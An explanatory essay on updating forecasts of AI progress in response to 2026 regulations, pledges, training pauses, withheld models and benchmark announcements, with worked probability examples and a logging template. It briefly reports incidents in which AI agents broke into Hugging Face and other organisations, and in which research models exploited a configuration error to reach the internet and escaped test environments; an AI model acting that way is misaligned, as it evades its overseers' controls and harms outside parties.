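To judge how much a law or pledge should change the chance of a slowdown, a forecaster can ask:

1. Is it binding?
2. When does it apply?
3. Whom does it cover?
4. Who enforces it?
5. Does it require anything that developers were not already doing?

Four measures from 2026 give quite different answers:

| | Binding? | Applies from | Covers | Enforcer | Anything new? |
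|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Providers of such models in the EU | European Commission | Outside inspection, possible loss of market access |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Yes | December 2027 and August 2028 | Uses such as recruitment, credit and medical devices | Mainly national authorities | Yes, but not for training frontier models |
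| White House accord | No | First deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | Six companies | None | External auditors, board committees |
| US–China dialogue | No | Announced in September 2026 | Two governments | None | A channel for incident alerts |

A measure can pass all five tests and still be irrelevant to AI progress. On 2 December 2026 the EU began applying a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that breaches can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. The penalty is serious, but developers can avoid it without slowing the training of their next models.

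### The EU's powers and its postponed duties

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For Anthropic, 3% of revenue over the previous twelve months would be about $1 billion, less than 1% of the money it held before its share sale. A restriction on access could cost a company more. But the restricted model would still exist, so forecasts of what companies release in Europe would change more than forecasts of what AI can do.

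Much of what the rules require is paperwork. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already has sections on reporting incidents to outsiders, documenting models and consulting external experts. These duties therefore give little reason to expect slower progress.

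A current legal dispute could make the rules matter more. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations during tests. By early December it was planning formal proceedings, possibly that month, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information. The AI Act exempts research activities, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

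If the Commission's reading prevails, companies will have to satisfy a regulator about how they run experiments, long before they release anything. Forecasters should give that legal question more weight than the opening of proceedings, which is already likely given Bloomberg's report.

In July, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, a move widely reported as a retreat. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used in areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The postponement matters for forecasts of how quickly European employers and hospitals adopt AI, but hardly for forecasts about the Automated Coder (AC). According to Legal 500, systems already on the market before these dates fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Some companies may therefore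 hurry to launch in late 2027, which would make adoption look as if it had suddenly sped up.

### State laws and the White House accord

Illinois and New York have their own laws on frontier AI, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. A state law can affect a developer everywhere if it governs how models are trained or tested, since companies rarely build a separate model for one state. The fifth test is harder to pass. In November, Mother Jones described requirements for independent audits as slowly taking shape in state laws, in agreements with the White House and in Congress, while evaluators such as METR still depended on company policies for access. Better evidence would be a developer having to accept an audit it did not want, or changing a training run because of an audit.

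Six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

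The accord has become somewhat more specific since October. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Forecasters can check whether the companies meet these deadlines. If companies miss them without consequence, the accord deserves even less weight, but a company can meet them all without slowing down.

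The accord may matter more as permission for rivals to meet and agree on safety standards, which is how thezvi interpreted it. Competitors who want to slow down together need such permission, because an agreement to hold back products can break competition law. However, Baker Botts notes that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned companies not to use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. A joint statement about auditors would therefore be weak evidence of a coming slowdown, while a government-approved joint limit on training would be strong evidence.

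### The US–China dialogue

When the US and China announced their AI dialogue in September, the White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and to have a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), a summary of CNBC's reporting, adds that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had publicly explained who would staff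 the channel or what would follow an alert.

The US-China summit on 19 November changed little. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the guardrail Bessent described was that people should always be involved in AI's military decisions, which does not limit training. The Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and Washington had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting.

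A forecaster could still raise the chance of a joint slowdown in 2028 or later by one or two percentage points, because governments that already have a channel for talking to each other can react faster to a disaster, but she has almost no reason to change a forecast for 2027.

### Company pauses

Forecasters can apply similar tests to a company's own decisions: what the company gave up, how long the decision lasted, how easily the company can reverse it, and whether rivals followed. OpenAI did give something up in its two training pauses of 2026, but the pauses were short, partial and easily reversed.

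After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI said raising the security of its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company had a reason to emphasise the sacrifice, but delaying training while rivals continue does lose it ground.

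The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it then had teams of agents attack its own systems, and that the agents found ways to escape their test environments, move between machines and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

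A two-week pause normally delays a milestone by two weeks at most. If the milestone's probability is rising by two percentage points a month around the forecast's deadline, a two-week delay lowers the forecast by about one point. The delay is probably shorter than the pause, since staff can analyse old results and plan new experiments while the training systems are idle.

The leader's margin over its rivals also limits how far a pause can delay frontier progress. If a rival is one month behind and keeps going, a six-month pause at the leading company delays the first arrival at a given capability by only one month. The pause has a much larger effect on a forecast of which company reaches that capability first.

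A pause can matter more if it signals a longer one. Suppose the forecaster from the opening calculation thinks a pause like OpenAI's is twice as likely if a serious slowdown is coming as if it isn't. Her probability of a slowdown rises from 10% to 18%, and her forecast falls from 46% to 43%. Then the company resumes training within two weeks. She considers this 95% likely if no slowdown is coming and 60% likely if one is, so her probability of a slowdown falls to 12% and her forecast recovers to 45%. A forecaster who repeatedly updates on pauses but ignores resumptions will come to overestimate the chance of a slowdown.

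If a company stopped all training for two weeks three times a year, it would lose about 12% of its training time, and a milestone two years away would slip by about three months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives some reason to expect more pauses. It reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the company's repairs.

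The safeguards that remain after a pause can also delay research more than the pause itself. OpenAI barred its training systems from the internet. If such restrictions slowed research by only 2%, a milestone two years away would slip by half a month, about as much as it would from a two-week pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework for this. If it adopts a strict one, forecasters should expect small, regular delays instead of occasional pauses.

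### Rewritten policies and pledges to slow down

A company can easily abandon a promise about the future. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

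How much this should change a forecast depends on how much the forecaster trusted the old promise. If she had given it a 5% chance of causing a serious slowdown, she can remove at most those five percentage points, which would raise her forecast by two percentage points. The new policy also makes a pause at Anthropic depend on its rivals, so a strong model from OpenAI or Google now makes one less likely, even if Anthropic's own models have become more dangerous.

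In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic has since said that it is giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. This access lets outsiders see more of the company's work but does not slow AI development.

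Coordination would affect the forecast far more, but it requires a limit that companies can measure. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that in November OpenAI proposed using its perplexity scores, described in the section on trends, as a measure for pacing. A proposal like this makes an agreement easier to write and check. A forecaster should wait to make a large update until several leading companies accept a numerical limit and somebody else verifies it. The case for a large update is stronger if one of those companies then delays a model to stay below the limit.

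### Models that the public does not see

Release decisions create a different problem, because forecasters usually measure progress with public models. In late September OpenAI pulled its planned GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. A day later it released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index of test results, one point below the existing GPT-6 Astra. Someone who tracked only OpenAI's best public score would have seen no progress that week, although the company had trained a newer flagship model.

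OpenAI gave up a product launch because of the decision, but the delay lasted less than two months, since GPT-6.2 Astra was available by late November. Rivals did not withdraw their models in response. The decision is good evidence that alignment failures can delay a release, but weak evidence that they will delay the next advance in capability.

Withholding models also distorts trends. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every four months, but the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grows from two months to five over a year. The public sees only nine months of progress that year, and the doubling time appears to be 5.3 months. If companies cut the delay back to two months over the following year, the public sees fifteen months of progress, and the doubling time appears to fall to 3.2 months. A forecaster could report a slowdown and then an acceleration even though the underlying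 rate never changed.

Public models also understate the level of AI capability. With a five-month delay, the best unreleased model's horizon is about 2.4 times that of the best public one. The gap could be larger if companies mainly withhold models that are dangerously capable. But OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, so it may not have been much stronger than the models already on sale.

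Forecasters can reduce these errors by plotting each model at the date its training finished, if the company discloses it, and by giving more weight to outsiders who have seen unreleased models. They should also check whether a question resolves when a system exists or when the public can use it.

Announcing a model before the public can use it is good evidence that the model exists, but much weaker evidence of how well it works. When Google presented Gemini 4 Argon with strong benchmark scores before letting the public use it, thezvi thought it was far too early to judge the model.

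### Is most of this news noise?

The events of 2026 support people who expect strategic news to have little effect on AI progress. Even after a large attack by AI agents, OpenAI resumed training within weeks, the White House chose a voluntary accord, and the US–China dialogue did not restrict the speed of development. The EU first used its new powers to send questions to more than 30 companies. Baker Botts notes that the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. None of the measures discussed here requires a developer to train more slowly, so a forecaster who ignored all of this news would have lost very little accuracy about AI's abilities so far.

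There is also evidence for the opposing view, that policy can change suddenly after an incident. Crowell & Moring links a June order for voluntary government testing of new models to fears about the models' hacking skills. Baker Botts reports that pressure from some federal agencies increased after the summer's breaches, and the FTC opened an investigation into several AI companies. By the end of September, an administration that had opposed new rules had signed the accord and agreed to the alert channel with China. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that Brussels was considering a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. Investigators, auditors and diplomatic contacts would therefore already be in place when the next incident occurred.

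A forecaster can include both views by separately estimating the chance of a serious incident and the chance that governments or companies respond with a slowdown. Suppose she gives a 30% chance to an incident worse than the Hugging Face attack before her deadline. She puts the chance of a slowdown at 40% if such an incident occurs and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance of a slowdown is then 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5%, and more than three quarters of that comes from the case where the incident occurs. If she still gives the milestone a 50% chance without a slowdown and 10% with one, her forecast for it is 44%. The forecast would fall to 34% if the incident occurred, apart from anything the incident revealed about AI's abilities, and rise to 48% if she became sure there would be no such incident.

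The Hugging Face attack is also evidence about the 40%. Many people would have expected such an event to bring tough restrictions, but the responses were mild. If she lowers the 40% to 25% for this reason, the total chance of a slowdown falls to 11%. She should be reluctant to go much lower, because an attack on a technology company is weak evidence of how governments would react to an incident that killed people.

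## How to set up and record updates

A forecaster can do the calculations in the earlier sections only if she knows what she believed before the news, and people often don't. One reader of the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update commented that their forecasts lay between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. The reader withdrew the claim after checking the numbers, and added that their views were not very stable on reflection. A written record prevents this confusion and lets the forecaster see later which updates were mistakes.

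### What to write before the news

The record starts with the forecast distribution, its date, any condition it depends on, and an event defined clearly enough for a stranger to judge. *2025 in AI predictions* shows why a clear definition matters. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and defined AGI as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does. That definition was specific enough for *2025 in AI predictions* to mark the prediction false. Elon Musk's prediction of AI "smarter than any single human" was marked only "mostly false", because AI's abilities are so uneven. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* also calls for Anthropic to predict intermediate steps, so that people can check progress before the deadline.

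Next, a forecaster should record the assumptions that the predicted date depends on most. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of an older model by Ajeya Cotra. Her figures for spending and chip prices were nearly right, but she assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. That error alone was enough to spoil the forecast, and Cotra had said she was least sure of that input. Forecasters should look for indicators that bear on inputs this influential and uncertain, even if other inputs are easier to measure.

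Each indicator needs an expected value and a date. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) listed what its scenario implied for that year:

| Indicator | Value in *AI 2027* for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Uplift in AI software research | 1.9x |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion |
| 80% time horizon for coding | About three working weeks |

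The time horizon comes from the group's original model. Its newer model gives about a year for the same scenario, which is roughly four doublings longer. A result of three months would be above the original model's value but below the newer model's, so a forecaster should record which model her expected value comes from.

The list also has no column for how far each result should move the forecast, because the right amount differs between forecasters. As Epoch AI points out, some people expect AGI late because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly, and others because they think high scores mean little. A disappointing score supports the first view and hardly affects the second.

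An indicator can also stop measuring what it was chosen to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time taken for each task a poor measure of uplift. It helps to name a substitute indicator in advance, since a forecaster who chooses one after seeing the data can easily pick one that supports her forecast.

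### What to log afterwards

Once the news arrives, the log entry should record:

- what happened, who reported it and how reliable the report is
- the probability the forecaster had given it
- the likelihood ratio
- the assumption or parameter it affects
- the old and new distributions.

The AI Futures Project's April update did part of this well, since it tied its earlier dates to named inputs and gave old and new values for them. But it did not give the number of months each change contributed, so a reader could not reverse a single change if it turned out to be wrong.

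Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecasting error with unusual precision. Its author had expected AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be about twenty times as long. With an entry this specific, a forecaster knows which number to correct, whereas "AI coding is better than I thought" could justify changing almost anything.

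The note on reliability lets the forecaster correct an entry later. For METR's November report, the note would mention Anthropic's redactions. If Anthropic later publishes the missing evidence, the forecaster can revise that entry. She can do the same when somebody discredits a benchmark.

The log should give the whole distribution because its width can change in unexpected ways. The AI Futures Project said that a year of data should, on average, reduce the uncertainty about AC. But the uncertainty might grow if the data pointed to later dates, because growth in computing power and staff is expected to slow and the remaining probability would spread over more years.

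Entries that end in "no change" belong in the log too. Without them, the forecaster can't tell whether she has been ignoring a long series of small results that all point the same way.

### Scheduled reviews and alarms

A forecaster can review her forecast on fixed dates or whenever something important happens. The AI Futures Project has done both. In April it tentatively planned quarterly updates, but other work delayed the second-quarter update until August. In November, Lifland and colleagues published an extra update five days after METR's report.

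Reviewing only on fixed dates delays the response to big news, while reacting to single events produces more false alarms. Suppose a forecaster gets one measurement a month, with a random error that has a standard deviation of one unit. She wants to notice when the true level rises above what she expected. The table compares three rules, assuming the rise comes just after a review.

| Rule for reacting | False alarms | Average delay, rise of 1 unit | Average delay, rise of 3 units |
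|---|---|---|---|
| One result is 2 units too high | One every 44 months | 6.3 months | 1.2 months |
| One result is 1.5 units too high | One every 15 months | 3.2 months | 1.1 months |
| The quarter's average is 0.87 units too high | One every 45 months | 5.1 months | 3.0 months |

The 2-unit alarm and the quarterly review produce about the same number of false alarms. The review detects the small rise sooner because averaging three results removes some of the noise, while the alarm detects the large rise sooner because it can go off before the quarter ends. Lowering the alarm threshold to 1.5 units nearly halves the delay in detecting the small rise but triples the false alarms.

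It therefore makes sense to combine a quarterly review with an alarm set high enough that it rarely goes off. Forecasters can log smaller news as it arrives, which fits the evidence that accurate forecasters make frequent, small updates. A false alarm also does less harm if forecasters respond by opening the log and doing the calculation than if they announce a new date.

### Thresholds for different uses

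The harm done by reacting to a false alarm depends on what the forecast is for. Someone who publishes forecasts can easily change a number, but readers may take every change as a sign that something important happened. The forecaster could log every update but announce a new forecast only when it has moved by five points, or at the next quarterly review. Small updates in the same direction should add up towards the five points.

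An investor has to cover the cost of trading. Suppose a company's shares would be worth 40% more if AI automates coding by a certain date. If the probability of that rises by 2.5 percentage points, the shares become worth 1% more. If buying them costs 1% in fees and taxes, smaller updates are not worth acting on. Even a much larger update is no reason to buy if the share price already reflects the news.

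Emergency planners should often act on low probabilities. Preparation is worth its cost when

probability of the event > cost of preparing ÷ loss it would prevent

If a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50, planners should take it at any probability above 2%. At 3%, the precaution will turn out to be unnecessary 97% of the time, but it is still worthwhile. If it cost 20 units, planners should take it only at a probability above 40%. A plan can therefore have several thresholds, with the cheap steps first. The threshold for reversing an expensive step should be lower than the threshold for starting it, so that a forecast moving between 39% and 41% doesn't start and stop it every month.

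The threshold has to leave enough time to act. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring its own AI development, by the time it reaches its threshold for dramatically accelerated research. If these measures take six months, the company has to start when it thinks it could be six months from the threshold. If it waited for a measurement that clearly showed a doubling, it would start too late, especially since METR's range for the acceleration is so wide.

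Planners also need to allow for the event coming late. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* criticises plans that need more time than 2027 may allow, and plans that assume the decisive events happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they don't.

### Measuring the world against *AI 2027*

A forecaster can write a detailed, dated story of the future and measure how fast events follow it, instead of tracking separate indicators. If events broadly follow the story, she estimates their pace and moves the remaining dates earlier or later to match. *AI 2027*, for example, appeared in April 2025 and places the full automation of coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months later. If events moved at 65% of the story's pace, this would take about 32 months and happen at the end of 2027.

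Such a story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that the group wanted specific hypotheses even where a particular one was unlikely. A forecaster tracking the scenario can accept such errors because she is measuring its pace and doesn't need every event to occur.

In its early 2026 grading, the AI Futures Project found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The individual results differed widely:

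| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

At a 65% pace, the scenario's move from automated coding to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029 if computing power and staff had kept growing at their old rate. The group expected that growth to slow, so its model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead. Rescaling therefore depends on whether the past pace will continue, which is often what the forecaster is trying to work out.

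The 65% also depends on how the group combined the measures. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the group considers less central than what AI can do. It therefore averaged the results within each category first, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. A pace of 84% would put automated coding seven months earlier than a pace of 65%.

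Some measures were faulty. The scenario's forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified was slightly higher than a model could score by solving only the fair problems. The graph of time horizons published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as the group's model implied for a scenario of this speed.

Revising the starting point of a forecast can distort measured progress, as happened with uplift. The AI Futures Project now thinks its estimate for early 2025 was too high, because METR had not yet published its first trial of AI coding tools. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original assumption for the start of the scenario, so uplift seemed to have barely grown. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the resulting score of 17% mostly reflected a new view of the level of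 uplift, not of its growth. To separate the two, a forecaster can publish the pace of progress calculated from both the old and new starting points.

By August 2026 the group put the pace at roughly 70–90%. It had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, and had begun to estimate uplift separately for public and internal models, so some of the rise from 65% may come from changes in the grading. The pace would be much lower if it were measured by AI's success on real tasks inside OpenAI, the evidence Naam prefers.

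Numbers cover only part of a scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027* judged that events in September 2025 were only about a month behind the scenario, but noted that these early predictions were the easiest to verify. By August 2026, the scenario's description of early 2026, which it called "Coding Automation", had held up well, but its account of mid-2026 had not. China apparently hadn't merged its AI projects, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario described.

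Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had a similar record. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that its technical forecasts held up but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. For instance, the scenario put American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. Nardo thinks politics will increasingly determine how AI develops. If so, a forecaster should not trust a scenario's account of governments just because its benchmark forecasts were right. She can rescale the technical dates and forecast the political events separately.

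### How intelligence analysts handle the problem

Intelligence agencies also have to revise judgments about uncertain events in front of their readers. In October 2002, an American intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes gave confident conclusions without explaining the confidence, and the weapons turned out not to exist. According to the National Intelligence University, Congress responded in 2004 by requiring checks on whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly. A directive, ICD 203, followed in 2007.

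The current version of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to state whether a major judgment has changed since their last report and what new information or reasoning led to the change. The explanation can be short but should not be boilerplate. Daily reports need to mention only changes. Reports should also, where appropriate, list indicators that would alter a judgment if detected. A forecaster does the same when she writes down her indicators.

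ODNI assigns fixed ranges to probability words, such as 55–80% for "likely". It also forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, since an analyst can be highly confident that an event is only 30% likely. Forecasters should give the number itself, because a forecast could move from 21% to 44% and still be "unlikely" on ODNI's scale.

For choosing between explanations, analysts have a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks how well each item fits each hypothesis. She looks mainly for evidence *against* a hypothesis, because an item that fits all of them cannot help her choose. Applied to the jump in Anthropic's scores in April 2026, the table might look like this:

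| Evidence | Lasting acceleration | One-off step | Fluke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview scores far above trend | Fits | Fits | Fits less well |
| Claude Opus 4.7 scores close to the old trend | Slightly against | Slightly against | Fits |
| Later unreleased models keep improving at the faster rate | Fits | Against | Against |

The first two rows don't help distinguish a lasting acceleration from a one-off step, although the evidence in the first produced most of the headlines. With this method, an analyst who counts the marks may treat weak and strong evidence alike. A forecaster can fix this by replacing the marks with probabilities, which means using likelihood ratios again.

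Participants in a *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* described annual reviews that check old reports against the standards in ICD 203. A forecaster can review a year of log entries the same way, including those in which she left her forecast unchanged.

### Asking an AI forecaster

A forecaster could save work by asking an AI for some of these probabilities. According to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, such a system is usually a leading model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. In November he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that these systems now equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions.

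To plan an update, however, she needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance of AC by 2028 *if* a certain result appears. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI did significantly worse than on ordinary ones and did not seem to fully understand the idea. Experts there told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse at this than top superforecasters, and they are working on a better test. Cassi, a British company with the top-ranked AI on Metaculus, disagrees. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports that Cassi is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them, but that is the company's own assessment.

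Questions about cause are even harder. An AI could in principle forecast every combination of the relevant conditions and compare cases that differ in only one of them. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but feasible for a machine. At least one company tries something similar, though no study shows how well it works. The institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the result.

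These systems are particularly weak at forecasting AI progress. Like the best human forecasters, they have underestimated it year after year. Some experts regard this as one large, correlated error that may not recur, while others suspect that starting from historical base rates works badly in this field. Telling a system to assume a fast-progress view does not help, because the system then raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what the view implies.

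For now, a forecaster can use AI for ordinary questions, such as whether a company will publish a certain result by March, and treat its conditional answers as a second opinion. She can at least check that the answers are consistent. If an AI gives AC a 40% chance overall, 60% if a result appears and 45% if it doesn't, its answers are inconsistent, because the overall figure has to lie between the two conditional ones.

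### One announcement from start to finish

On 4 January 2027, an imaginary forecaster records her forecast for AC, conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. Her main assumption is about how fast AI's 80% time horizon grows on real programming work inside companies. She gives a 40% chance that it doubles every three months and a 60% chance that it doubles every six. She gives AC a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if the fast rate holds and a 30% chance if the slow one does, which makes 42% overall.

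Her indicator is the internal horizon reported by Larkfield, an invented company. It was 30 minutes in September 2026, and she asks whether Larkfield will report at least two hours on the same tasks by the end of March. She gives this a 50% chance at the fast rate and 20% at the slow one, so 32% overall. An AI forecaster gives 30%, which is close enough that she keeps her estimate. If the result appears, the likelihood ratio of 2.5:1 will raise her forecast for AC by the end of 2028 from 42% to 49%. If it doesn't, the forecast will fall to 39%. She will publish a new forecast early if her forecast moves by five points, and otherwise wait for her review on 31 March.

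On 9 March Larkfield announces a horizon of two hours, and newspapers report that its AI has become four times as capable in six months. The forecaster had decided in advance that this result would call for an immediate review, so she reads the company's post the same day. She learns from it that Larkfield has removed ambiguous tasks from its collection. Nobody outside the company has checked the two-hour figure.

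The result is therefore not quite the one she had planned for. She thinks Larkfield would have made this announcement 90% of the time if AI had reached two hours on the old tasks, and 30% of the time if it hadn't. At the fast rate, the announcement had a probability of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. At the slow rate, it had 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%. The ratio is only 1.4:1. She gives the newspaper coverage no further weight, and writes:

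| Field | Entry for 9 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Larkfield reports an 80% horizon of two hours on internal work |
| Prior expectation | 32% for two hours on the old tasks |
| Reliability | Company's own figure, changed task collection, no outside check |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.4:1 for the fast rate, instead of the planned 2.5:1 |
| Parameter affected | Chance that the horizon doubles every three months: 40% → 49% |
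| Old distribution for AC | 2027: 13%; 2028: 29%; 2029–2032: 31%; later or never: 27% |
| New distribution for AC | 2027: 15%; 2028: 30%; 2029–2032: 30%; later or never: 25% |
| Action | AC by the end of 2028 rises from 42% to 45%, less than five points, so publish at the review on 31 March |
| Revisit if | Larkfield reruns the old tasks: move to 49% if the horizon is at least two hours, 39% if it is shorter |
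| Why not a larger update | Removing ambiguous tasks could have produced much of the gain, so the announcement was fairly likely even at the slow rate |
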